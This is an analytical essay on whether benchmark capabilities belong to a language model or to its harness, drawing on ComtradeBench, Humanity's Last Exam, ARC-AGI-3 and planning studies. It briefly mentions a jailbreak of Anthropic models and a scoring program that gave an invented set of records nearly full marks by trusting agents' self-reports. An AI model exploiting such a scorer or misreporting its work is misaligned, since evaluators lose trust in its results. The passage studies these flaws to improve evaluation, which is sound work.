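People who use such models may not notice the zero. Suppose a shopkeeper tells an assistant on Monday that a supplier has changed its name, and the assistant uses the new name on Friday. The model seems to have learned the name, but the harness may have pasted the whole of Monday's conversation into its input, which is possible if the model has a long *context window* (the amount of text it can take in at once). Or the harness may have used *retrieval*, in which software searches a store of documents and pastes in whatever looks relevant. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they can hide a missing ability. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025), a response to their proposal, says current models use these methods to "fake persistence". It objects to giving memory only a tenth of the score, arguing that a system that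 retains nothing between sessions lacks something essential to general intelligence.

People use workarounds too. A driver who can't read road signs without her glasses can still drive, though her licence may require her to wear them. A report that mentioned only her ability to drive or only her poor eyesight would mislead some readers. The same goes for the shopkeeper's assistant. If it reliably uses what people told it last week, the system has that capability, and the model's score of zero for memory storage is still correct.

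So the existence of a workaround doesn't refute the claim about the system. To refute it, Hendrycks and colleagues would need the premise about range, that the workaround fails at some point where the real ability wouldn't. This is often plausible. A search for the supplier's old name may not find the note about the new one, and a long enough history won't fit in any window. Such failures may also be hard to predict. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that because current models lack some of the processes behind human performance, our intuitions about how their behaviour will carry over from one task to another are badly wrong. In its example, Claude Code, a coding agent, repeatedly proposes invalid chess positions. It could have checked them with chess software it had already loaded, as a person who noticed the repeated failures probably would. *Cognitive Dark Matter* concedes that developers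 may fix this fault. If they use another workaround, we will have to find out where that one fails.

### Memory and lasting mental states

Some critics of AI agents would object to the shopkeeper's assistant even if its notes never failed. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, argue that it makes sense to say an agent has goals or carries out plans only if it remains identifiable as the same agent over time, with reasonably consistent properties. They think agents built on language models struggle to meet this condition because the model keeps no record of earlier calls, the same input can produce different outputs, small changes of wording can have large effects, and everything reaches the model as text.

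Adding a memory doesn't help, in their view, because it is "just another form of context". The stored notes never change the model, which only receives a longer input at the next call. A conventional agent updates an internal state after each step, they say, whereas a language model may only produce text that stands in for one. They conclude that these agents have no mental states in any traditional sense. An agent's "state of mind" is something observers infer from its outputs. They also point out that two agents can share one model while using different stores of notes, and that one agent can switch stores halfway through a job, so it may be unclear how many agents there are.

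Perrier and Bennett respond to the objection that people and companies change too. They say that a person persists however anyone describes her, and a company persists because of stable legal practices, but an agent of this type depends on how someone selects and arranges a body of text. They also respond to the objection that only performance matters, saying that instability could have serious consequences in complex, high-stakes work. They allow that instability may matter little in some cases, and that how far it undermines agency is largely an empirical question.

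Perrier and Bennett are right that notes don't change the model. But to infer from this that the *system* has no lasting state is the fallacy of composition. Ark's memory, for example, changes after every step and affects the next. For the stronger conclusion about mental states, Perrier and Bennett need the premise that text stored outside the network is the wrong kind of thing to be part of one. Their support for it is mostly that agents contradict their notes or lose track of them, which is evidence about reliability. Constant failures of this kind would make an agent a poor one under any account of mental states, and an agent that rarely failed this way would be a problem for their argument. Their position paper includes no experiments, and they ask for tests that would measure how stable these agents are.

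### Seven models with identical output

The premise that one part accounts for all of a system's performance is the easiest to check, because one can replace the other parts and see whether performance changes. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* with ComtradeBench, their own test, in which an agent collects records from a simulated trade-statistics service. The service sends duplicates, returns temporary errors and mixes summary rows in with the data. The agent has to fetch every page, retry after errors, remove the duplicates and summary rows, and submit the rest.

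The published results looked odd because a script with no language model scored 96.8 out of 100, while agents using two leading models, Kimi and Claude, both averaged 97.5. Zhang and colleagues found two causes. The harness was doing the retrying, paging, cleaning and submitting, which the test was supposed to measure. The scoring program checked the form of a submission and what the agent reported about its own work, but never compared the records with the correct ones. It gave an invented set of records 0.987 out of 1, the same score as the correct set.

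To separate the two causes, they ran seven models on one task under two harnesses, the original and a slim one that left all these decisions to the model. Each model had five runs per harness, with different random faults. They scored every run both with the original program and with F₁, which compares the submitted records with the correct ones. F₁ is 2PR/(P + R), where *precision* (P) is the share of submitted records that are correct and *recall* (R) is the share of correct records that the agent submitted, so a perfect submission scores 1.

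With the original harness, all seven models submitted byte-identical data on every run. They all scored 0.987 with the original program and 1.000 on F₁, so better scoring alone did not distinguish them. With the slim harness, four models still had a perfect F₁, but GPT-4o fell to 0.400, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B fell to zero.

The first result clearly refutes the ownership claim that Llama-3.3-70B itself had the ability to collect clean data under these conditions, because the harness made the decisions that mattered. The models did fill in a few blanks in a template, but it made no difference which of the seven did so. The existence claim still holds. Every submission under the original harness was correct, so the system as a whole did collect clean data.

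The zeros under the slim harness are limited evidence that a capability was absent, because that harness also made the model write out every cleaned record again in its final submission. Llama collected about 83% of the records when an intermediate harness did the paging and wrote the final file, but it submitted an empty file under the slim one, so part of its failure was clerical. GPT-4o had more trouble adapting when a request failed. In a follow-up of 30 runs on the same task, it always began by requesting page 0 from a service that numbers its pages from 1. It eventually tried page 1 and succeeded in 14 runs, but in the other 16 it repeated the same request until it gave up, though the error message wrongly suggested that trying again might help.

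The comparison of harnesses covers one task, with five runs per cell, on a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues built themselves. They also found some sign of the same problem on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, where changing only the harness moved one model's score by up to 0.267. But each combination was tested on only 15 tasks, and repeating one combination unchanged moved its score by 0.133, so much of that difference may be noise.

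Zhang and colleagues state that a score on any test of this type is evidence about the model only if the model makes every decision that the test claims to measure. If the harness makes any of those decisions, they say, the testers should either hand them over to the model or report the score as the performance of the system.

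## The view that the capability is real but belongs to the whole system, not the model

If a harness contributed much to a score, the score can be genuine but wrongly credited to the model. *Stop Reporting System-Level AI Reasoning as Individual Model Capability*, a position paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that the results people quote for the most capable models have this problem. It accepts that the systems achieved their scores but objects to crediting the model.

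### One model and four exam scores

The paper's example is Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of difficult questions in mathematics, the natural sciences and the humanities. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, scores 41.4%, and GPT-5.5 Pro scores 57.2%. Pro uses the same network but adds parallel test-time compute, meaning it spends extra computation on several lines of work at once while answering. It also had tools in the run that scored 57.2%. According to the paper, leaderboards list both results as "GPT-5.5", so a 15.8-point difference that comes from the rest of the system looks like an improvement in the model.

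That difference combines two changes. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gives the score for every combination of them:

| | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 43.1% | 57.2% |

Tools add 10.8 points to the ordinary version and 14.1 to Pro. The Pro setting adds 1.7 points without tools and 5.0 with them. Tools account for between 68% and 89% of the gap, depending on whether one adds the tools or the Pro setting first. Most of the gap comes from the tools and rather little from the parallel computation, though the paper is right that it doesn't come from a better model.

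OpenAI's announcement discloses all of this, with a separate column for Pro and a separate row for tools. Copying out a single number loses that information. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* criticizes the exam's official leaderboard for excluding tools, and a leaderboard with that rule could not list the 57.2%.

In the same announcement, GPT-5.5 beat its predecessor, GPT-5.4, by 1.6 points without tools and by 0.1 with them, so changing the configuration mattered far more than changing the model. GPT-5.4 Pro with tools, at 58.7%, finished slightly ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro led GPT-5.5 by three points without tools and trailed it by 0.8 with them. Comparing one company's score with tools to another's without them would therefore mostly reflect the effect of the tools.

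The position paper reports an audit of 26 entries on 11 benchmarks, which found that undisclosed differences of this sort were pervasive. It sorts systems into four levels of inference complexity and proposes a reporting protocol that accounts for how much computation each system used. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) goes further and recommends publishing a curve of success against computation, because a single score can't show whether a system would have kept improving with more computation.

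Some benchmark designers already publish part of this information. *FrontierCS 2* (2026) lists each agent's harness, its version, the reasoning effort and the output limit, and leaves unconfirmed values blank. *What Can a Leaderboard Certify?* (2026) ranks complete systems for writing biomedical literature reviews and names the underlying model on every row. Such lists help people compare like with like, but they don't show which parts of a system produced its result. They also don't make a bad test valid. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026), which proposes a scoring scheme for disclosure, warns that a paper could get full marks and still have used the wrong benchmark, or a model that had seen the answers in training.

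### The ship's navigation team

The position paper bases its argument on *distributed cognition*, the theory that a cognitive process can span several people and their tools. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins developed the theory partly by watching a navigation team on a US Navy ship, and described the team in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995).

Near land, the team has to work out the ship's position every few minutes. Two sailors, one on each side of the bridge, sight landmarks through a telescopic instrument and read their bearings. They report the bearings by telephone to a third sailor, who writes them in a log. A fourth draws each bearing as a line on the chart, and the ship is where the lines cross. Three lines usually form a small triangle rather than meeting at one point. If the triangle is large, the team knows that something has gone wrong. Neither of the sailors taking bearings could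 have known this from his own reading.

Hutchins holds that the team and its instruments have cognitive properties that no member has, and that testing the sailors one at a time would miss these properties. But in the open sea, where there is more time, one person can take, record and plot the bearings. He can't do this alone every few minutes in a narrow channel. So whether a capability is system-level can depend on the conditions in the claim.

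The comparison supports the claim that a capability can belong to the whole system, but it doesn't help much in working out how much each component contributes. Sailors can change places, whereas a tool that runs tests could never take over the model's job of writing a patch. One could agree with everything Hutchins says about the team and still think that one component of an AI system is far harder to replace than the rest.

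### What a model would do if it tried

A rival view attributes the capability to the model itself. In *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin propose, roughly, that a model has the capability to do X if it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". They spend much of the paper specifying what "tried" means for something that may have no intentions.

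Philosophers have long analysed human abilities in this way. A pianist who is asleep can still play the piano, because she would succeed if she woke up and tried. She would also need a piano, but we don't credit part of her skill to the piano. If she sat down at a player piano already loaded with a roll of music and produced a sonata, however, we would learn nothing about her ability.

The short formula doesn't settle which of these cases an AI system resembles. A model can't read a file unless software opens it, so a network tested without any help can do almost nothing. If all help is allowed, the model gets credit for whatever the harness does. A sensible rule would be to allow only background conditions that leave the model to do the thing in question. A calculator is a fair background condition for testing whether a model can plan a family's taxes, but not whether it can do long division.

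Under this rule, the original harness in Zhang and colleagues' trade-records test was a player piano, because it made the decisions itself. Their slim harness was closer to an ordinary piano. The rule also explains how "the model can do this" and "the model needs a harness to do this" can both be true. Anyone applying the rule still has to say what the claim is about, and for a broad claim like "repairs software", people will disagree about which steps are part of the repair.

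### A proposer and its checkers

In 2024 Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues proposed a design that divides the work explicitly. Their position paper is called *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, and its title already contains the third position. The design works as follows:

1. The model proposes a complete plan.
2. External checkers test it. If the problem is to rearrange stacks of blocks, a checker might simulate the moves and find that the fourth one lifts a block with another still on top.
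3. Software turns the complaints into a new input, and the model proposes another plan.
4. The loop ends when every checker accepts the plan or the allowed number of rounds runs out.

Any plan that comes out of the loop meets all the conditions that the checkers test, however unreliable the model is. This guarantee is only as good as the checkers' description of the world. If it leaves out that one of the blocks is glued to the table, the loop can approve a plan that fails. Nor does the loop guarantee that it will find a plan. Suppose that each proposal has the same chance *p* of being right, independently of the others. The chance of success within *k* rounds is then 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With *p* = 0.1 and 15 rounds this comes to about 79%, but if the model never proposes a correct plan it stays at zero. (The complaints are supposed to improve on this by making later proposals better.)

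Kambhampati and colleagues reported that the loop solved 82% of ordinary block-stacking problems within 15 rounds. When they disguised the same problems by replacing the familiar words with unrelated ones, it solved only about 10%. The checker was equally exact in both cases, so the difference came from the model's proposals. The whole loop could solve these problems, and it needed both parts.

Models have since become much better at planning without outside checkers. Later in 2024, members of the same group found that OpenAI's o1-preview by itself solved 97.8% of a standard set of block-stacking problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier LLMs* found GPT-5 competitive with LAMA, a well-known conventional planning program, on problems in a standard planning language, though disguising the problems still lowered its score. The claim that "LLMs can't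 plan" meant that the planning ability didn't belong to the model, and it is out of date for problems like these.

The guarantee is still useful because the user of a model that is right 97.8% of the time doesn't know which plans are in the other 2.2%. Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026) make this argument with sudoku in *Certified Correctness in Neural Constraint Reasoning Requires Symbolic Integration*. Neural solvers can break the rules on unfamiliar puzzles even when their confidence scores are high. Finding a solution may take an exponentially long search, but the number of steps needed to check one grows only with the square of the grid's width. They say a system should include an exact checker where rules are strict and checking is this fast. So even when a model can find most valid solutions alone, delivering only valid ones can still be a capability of the system.

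### Whether the symbolic parts deserve the credit

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gives most of the credit to the parts of the system other than the model. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), he pointed out that leading models did better when they could write and run code. A code interpreter is a *symbolic* system, meaning that it applies exact rules to explicit symbols. Marcus had argued for decades that AI would need such systems as well as neural networks, and he took the results as evidence that he was right.

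The checkers in Kambhampati's loop fit this view well, because the guarantee comes entirely from them. The exam scores fit it less well, because GPT-5.5 without tools still scored about four-fifths as high as it did with them. "Tools" can also include web search, which brings in text that someone else wrote and need not involve symbolic reasoning.

A better reply to Marcus is that an interpreter runs whatever program it receives. Interpreters have existed since the 1950s, and none has answered an exam question unaided. The model has to identify when a calculation would help, write the program and use the result. If removing the interpreter lowers the score, the system depended on it, but removing the model would lower the score further.

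This reply doesn't undermine Marcus's case for hybrid systems, which requires only that a network with symbolic parts can do things the network can't do alone. The evidence supports that for at least some tasks. But this is a claim about the whole system, and it gives no reason to credit one part instead of another.

### If only systems are ever used

Some people would say that arguing over the model's share is pointless because nobody uses a model by itself. *AI as systems not just models*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, comes close to this view. It infers that "math capability" isn't a property of the underlying model, because a model's output depends entirely on its input and small changes in wording can alter its performance a good deal.

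Even the "no tools" scores give this view some support. OpenAI ran its tests with the reasoning effort set to "xhigh", in a research environment whose output may differ slightly from ChatGPT's, and someone had to decide how to present the questions. The 41.4% is therefore the score of a small system made up of the model and this setup.

The inference still seems hasty. An engine can't move anyone until someone installs it in a car, but engineers can measure its power on a test bench, and a mechanic can install it in a different car. Similarly, companies license and release models separately from any particular harness, and the experiments by Lewis and by Fan and colleagues depended on changing the harness while keeping the model the same. Researchers can therefore find out how a model's contribution varies with the system around it.

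It is also unclear what counts as the same model. In *Model identity in machine learning is a convention, not a property*, Glukhov (2026) argues that no finite set of tests can show that two trained networks behave alike everywhere, and that networks with different structures can compute the same function. He thinks people can still talk about models as stable objects, but wants them to say what they mean by "the same". This affects whether a capability belongs to the model or the whole system, because developers can train a network to do what a harness used to do. The work then belongs to the model, although a user might notice no difference.

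So it makes sense to ask what the model can do, provided the answer is limited to stated harnesses. "This model can repair software" then means that it would succeed in a stated range of harnesses in which the model itself does the repairing.

### Rules for models and evidence about systems

Governments also have to decide what a capability belongs to before they can regulate it. In June 2026 a US export-control directive suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic complied by switching both off for all customers. Anthropic understood the directive to be a response to a *jailbreak*, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, which essentially consisted of asking a model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The government lifted the directive on 30 June, after its researchers had tested the safeguards.

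Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, argue that the evidence concerned a model with a particular prompt and task, but the rule restricted the model itself. Anthropic said that other public models could find the same flaws without any jailbreak. Riegler and colleagues note that there was no shared way to settle how much the jailbreak had added or which component had added it.

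In their own experiment, they planted nine security flaws in a program of about 550 lines and searched for them with a system built around a very small model (1.2 billion parameters). The full system found all nine. When they removed their handmade parts, including pattern-matching rules and a set of prepared test inputs, the same model pointed to two of the nine faulty lines and couldn't produce an input that triggered any of the flaws. Even in the full system, the one flaw credited to the model had already been found by another component. Reporting that "a 1.2-billion-parameter model finds nine flaws out of nine" would therefore credit the model with the work of conventional software.

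The experiment used a single program, and Riegler and colleagues had revised their system over five versions against the same nine flaws. They accept that the perfect score therefore means little, and rely on the gap between nine and zero. But the revisions raised the higher score, so the gap might well be smaller on a new program. They also didn't try a larger model, and say they can't tell whether one would have closed the gap on its own. They therefore don't claim that systems matter more than models, only that a score for the model alone can mislead.

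Riegler and colleagues think that people who assemble a harness should have a duty to assess a capability if they create much of it, but European law doesn't clearly impose one. The EU's AI Act assigns duties to providers, deployers, distributors and importers. Under the European Commission's guidance of July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than about a third of the computation used to train the original. Building a harness takes no training computation. Anyone who puts an AI system into service arguably already counts as a provider, but Riegler and colleagues reply that this may not cover a harness that its builders use only internally and never put on the market.

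They also explain why the model's developer can't do the whole assessment. Its tests show what the model did with the prompts and harness the developer tried. Someone with a better harness may get better results from the model, so the developer's result is a lower bound. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) similarly warns that success depends so much on how a user sets the task that it is particularly hard to be sure a capability is absent.

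As Riegler and colleagues admit, this is also the best argument for restricting models. If nobody can predict which capabilities other people's harnesses will bring out in a model, limiting access to it is a reasonable precaution. The argument also shows that capability can't be a property of the system alone, because the worry is about what the model would contribute to systems nobody has built yet. Riegler and colleagues therefore want both restrictions on models and a duty to assess systems. The restrictions would still be necessary against attackers, who won't assess anything, while the duty would fall on those who publish or rely on capability figures.

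OpenAI's safety testing of GPT-5.5 partly accounts for the difference between a model and the system built on it. OpenAI generally treats results for the ordinary version as strong evidence about GPT-5.5 Pro, since the underlying model is the same, but it tests Pro separately where it judges that the extra computation could materially change the risk.

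## Which parts count as the system: memory, tools and the ARC-AGI-3 dispute

People can't credit a capability to a whole system without agreeing on what the system includes. An agent's network is clearly part of it, but it is harder to decide whether the agent's notes, the software that stores them and the programs it can run are too. Philosophers debated a similar question, whether a man's notebook could be part of his mind, long before AI companies argued about the puzzle games in ARC-AGI-3.

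### Otto's notebook

Andy Clark and David Chalmers's *The Extended Mind* (1998) describes Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps a notebook of whatever he needs to remember. He hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, looks up the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Inga hears about it too, recalls the address and goes. Clark and Chalmers hold that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address, and that Otto believed it before he opened his notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. Their principle is that we should call a process cognitive wherever it happens if we would call it cognitive in someone's head.

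They don't extend this to every book in the library. Otto always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily and trusts its entries without checking them. He also accepted each entry when he wrote it down, though they are less sure that this is necessary.

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa reply that being coupled to a process doesn't make something part of it. The metal strip in a thermostat bends as the room warms, and its bending changes the room's temperature, but the bending happens only in the strip. In their view, Otto thinks with his brain and uses a notebook. To count as part of his memory, the notebook would have to work as memory does. For example, people recall the first and last items of a list best, and a notebook has no such pattern.

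Ark, the small repair agent, has a record of its earlier steps that serves as its notebook and is always available because every input includes it. Clark and Chalmers' conditions give good reason to count the record as part of the system that repairs the software, unless the model keeps producing output that contradicts it, which would violate their condition about trust. The case for counting a web search is much weaker, because strangers wrote the pages and the agent may never have seen them before.

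Adams and Aizawa would say that Ark's model uses its notes. They could still agree that the catalogue gets repaired, just as they agree that Otto reaches the museum. The disagreement therefore concerns ownership. If the notes are part of the agent, someone who takes them away is testing a damaged agent. If they are an aid, someone who leaves them in is testing an agent with help. (Adams and Aizawa's standard is no great comfort to anyone who wants to credit the bare network, which may not remember things as people do either.)

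### Games without instructions

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of 135 small computer games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels require players to combine what they learned in earlier ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation kept only the games that at least two of them finished.

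Anyone can play and study 25 of the games. The Foundation keeps 55 more for testing commercial models (the "semi-private" set) and another 55 for its prize competition. Several reports of the dispute mixed up scores from different sets.

The score depends on how many actions a player takes as well as on whether it finishes. The human baseline for a level, *h*, is roughly the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. An AI that completes the level in *a* actions scores (*h*/*a*)², capped at 1.15. If the baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so a player that completes only the first three levels at human pace scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. The total score is the average over all the games.

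Reasoning and tool calls don't count as actions in ARC-AGI-3, so anything that helps a system reason before it acts can raise its score.

### The rule against harnesses

The Foundation decided that its official scores would involve no harness, so every model would receive the same short instructions and no tools. It wanted to measure the AI's intelligence, not the intelligence people had put into a system for playing these games. To show that a high score on the public games might mean little, it published a program that gets 100% on all 25 by replaying moves people had made. Under the official rule, the best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%.

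Even with "no harness", some software had to show the model each grid, carry out the action named in its reply and include that reply in the next input. The model could therefore use its replies as notes. The Foundation also acknowledged that a company's model might use tools that outsiders couldn't see. In practice, it had drawn the system's boundary at the *API*, the interface through which outside software sends requests to a company's model.

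Some of the Foundation's evidence for the rule came from a harness built at Duke University, which let a model write and run Python code to search its history of moves. On a variant of the game TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% both ways. The Foundation concluded that success with such harnesses on games their designers had seen does not carry over to new games. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* also describes TR87 as a known game and BP35 as an unfamiliar one.

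The details don't fit this description well. According to the Foundation's own paper, the harness builders worked on three games, LS20, FT09 and VC33, and had no access at the time to the rest of the public set. TR87 is not one of the three. So the harness apparently helped enormously on one game its designers hadn't seen and not at all on another. Two games are too few to show how often such help would carry over. The result better supports the Foundation's other conclusion, that the grid format was not what held the models back, since Opus 4.6 could succeed with that format.

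Such a harness does not achieve much by itself either. The ARC Prize Foundation awarded its first milestone prize of 2026 to the Duck, a similar design built around a small open model. Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, reports that the Duck scored 1.21 out of 100 on the hidden competition games.

The Foundation expected the most general ideas from harnesses to end up behind the API. It pointed out that step-by-step prompting began as something outsiders added to a model and later became part of OpenAI's o1. Once an idea is behind the API, the official rule counts it as part of the model.

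### Two settings in July

In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had helped solve open problems in mathematics, scored 7.8% on the official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. OpenAI's staff looked through its games to find out why. Models like Sol write out private reasoning before each reply, and the official harness discarded this reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and the brief notes that went with them, but not the plans behind those moves. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began dropping the oldest messages.

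OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the effect of two changes to the official harness. *Retained reasoning* keeps the model's private reasoning in the history, and *compaction* summarises a history that has grown too long, so that less of it is lost. With both settings on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI says it trains its models to work this way and uses the same settings in its own products.

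This comparison is fair because both scores come from the same games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* instead compares Sol's 38.3% on the public games with the 30.2% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored on the semi-private ones. That comparison is unfair because there is no reliable way to convert a score on one set into a score on the other. According to the Foundation's paper, the private games are significantly harder than the public ones, but according to ARC Prize's current testing policy, the public games are harder than the semi-private ones.

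Under the official harness, Sol was like Otto with a notebook that lost its oldest pages, while the people who set the human baseline could remember why they had made their last move. A test that removes most of an AI's memory and compares it with people who keep theirs isn't obviously neutral about which parts count as the AI.

Chollet responded by ruling out harnesses that were made for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format, but he accepted general API settings that nobody had developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that every customer could use. He conceded that this creates "a potential parity issue", since companies offer different settings, but thought it tolerable if testers report the settings and the cost.

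### Perfect scores on the public games

NVIDIA then reported a score of 100% for a system that combined Claude Opus 5 with AVO, an agent the company had used to speed up programs for its graphics chips. AVO has a lasting memory and a supervisor that checks for signs that the agent is stuck and can redirect it. NVIDIA says it adapted AVO to the games by changing only the game-specific tools and evaluation. The system completed all 183 levels of the 25 public games in 6,624 actions.

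NVIDIA's headline compares this with a "30% model baseline", but beneath it NVIDIA warns against treating the difference as a measure of what AVO contributed. The baseline is the 30.16% that ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* reports for different games and a different reasoning setting.

Even a perfect public score is hard to interpret, because the people who build a system can study the games first. Bedi (2026), in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, reports 100% for an agent using GPT-5.6 and 96.42% for the smaller Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had learned from manuals written by GPT-5.6. The manuals explained what players are supposed to work out for themselves. Flash could evidently follow good instructions, but its score is weak evidence of how well it would play a game that nobody had explained.

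Banwait's own system completed 143 of the 183 public levels but scored 16.53 out of 100 on the hidden competition games, which gives some idea of how much the choice of games matters. Part of the drop may be due to time, since the system had nine hours for each set and the competition set has more than twice as many games.

TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), an article on a Brazilian technology site, calls a newer OpenAI model the first to reach 100%. That can't be right for the public games, because NVIDIA and Bedi had both reported 100% on them months earlier.

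### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private games in two ways. Its Standard harness is a minimal one that treats every company's model alike and carries forward the notes that the model chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter harness uses whatever the company offers for managing long conversations. For Astra this meant retained reasoning, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and costs for six levels of reasoning effort. Four of them are shown here, with costs rounded to the nearest thousand dollars:

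| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Most headlines quoted 62.7% and 99.9%, which come from different levels of reasoning effort. When the effort level is the same, the gap is 35.9 points at "max" and 45.1 at "high". The adapter was also cheaper every time. ARC Prize's policy is to run each test once, so smaller oddities are weak evidence, such as Astra doing better with no reasoning effort than with low effort in the Standard harness.

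The adapter keeps Astra's reasoning "between requests", meaning from one model call to the next within a game. ARC Prize doesn't mention carrying reasoning over from one attempt at a game to another. That would be a much bigger advantage, because the score is supposed to count the actions a player needs when playing a game for the first time.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* states one reading of these results in its title. The best evidence for this reading is that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The opposite reading, which follows OpenAI's argument from July, is that the Standard harness suppressed an ability Astra already had.

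Saying that the harness produced the result is misleading if it suggests that the adapter played the games. Unlike the original harness in Zhang and colleagues' trade-records test, the adapter makes none of the decisions being tested. It contains no information about the games and mostly returns Astra's own earlier output to Astra.

Scores on ARC Prize's own harness also rose too much for this reading to be right. Karten's *Continual Harness* gives the best score as 0.50% at launch and 1.5% on 30 June. The best score was 30.16% on 24 July and 62.7% in September. ARC Prize kept its harness minimal over those six months, so most of the rise must come from the models. TNW accepts this, and calls the increase from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7% enormous.

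The claim of suppression is better supported, but it treats the adapter as the natural condition and the Standard harness as interference. The Standard harness provides all the information needed to solve each game and lets the model write notes. Astra got most of the way with those notes, and a model that chose its notes better might have got further. ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to succeed under these conditions. Keeping useful notes is an ability, and Otto depends on it.

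Banwait thinks the input format can also hide an ability. He gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the opening level of LS20 as a table of numbers, and it took 200 to 300 actions without finishing. Given a picture of the same board, it finished in 12 to 24 actions. It needed 6 when it also had a description of the layout and could run code. Each condition had only one trial. Pictures aren't essential, though, because NVIDIA's system completed every public level with the grid given only as text.

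The two readings mostly describe the same gap of about 36 points at maximum effort, either as a gain from the adapter or as a loss from the Standard harness. The scores don't show which setup is the right baseline, because that depends on whether the claim is about Astra as OpenAI's customers can use it or about what Astra can do when it can remember only what it writes down.

### Puzzles with thousands of moves

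A similar argument about tools had begun a year earlier. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing difficulty. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models' accuracy collapsed once the puzzles passed a certain size, and Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a fundamental limit to the models' reasoning.

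Khan and colleagues at Pfizer replied that the models had failed at execution. According to The Decoder's *Researchers push back on Apple study*, they objected that the models had to write out long solutions in plain text without tools, so small errors accumulated. A tower of *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 13 disks take at least 8,191. If a model gets each move right with probability 0.9999, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake, its chance of a perfect solution is 0.9999⁸¹⁹¹, or about 44%. With ten disks (1,023 moves) it is about 90%. A model could therefore use the right method and still fail more often than not on the 13-disk tower.

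This arithmetic explains only some of the failures. Shojaee and colleagues found that a model could make up to about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but no more than about five in a puzzle about ferrying people across a river. A first mistake after 100 moves suggests an accuracy nearer to 99% per move, at which a model would solve the ten-disk tower about 3 times in 100,000. Compounding errors could therefore explain the collapse on the tower but not on the river crossing, where a model with that accuracy would get through five moves on about 95% of its attempts.

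Khan and colleagues also tested models on river-crossing puzzles with a Python interpreter. OpenAI's o4-mini had output that a solvable puzzle was impossible when it had no interpreter. When given one, it detected an error in its first approach, changed its method and solved the puzzle. The older GPT-4o, given the same interpreter, followed a flawed strategy without detecting the flaw. So the interpreter let one of the two models solve harder puzzles.

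Whether the interpreter is a fair aid depends on the claim, as with the calculator and the family's taxes. It is fair for the claim that o4-mini can find a method for crossing the river, since o4-mini wrote the program and identified what was wrong with it, but not for the claim that o4-mini can carry out a long series of moves without making a mistake. Khan and colleagues recommend testing models both with and without tools.

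### Four tests for counting a part as inside

Chollet's answer to OpenAI ran several conditions together. One can ask whether a part is general purpose, whether people have it when they actually use the system, whether the model operates it, and whether it is free of knowledge about the task. These tests often disagree:

| Part | General purpose | Available in use | Operated by the model | Free of task knowledge |
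|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retained reasoning and compaction | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Python interpreter | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
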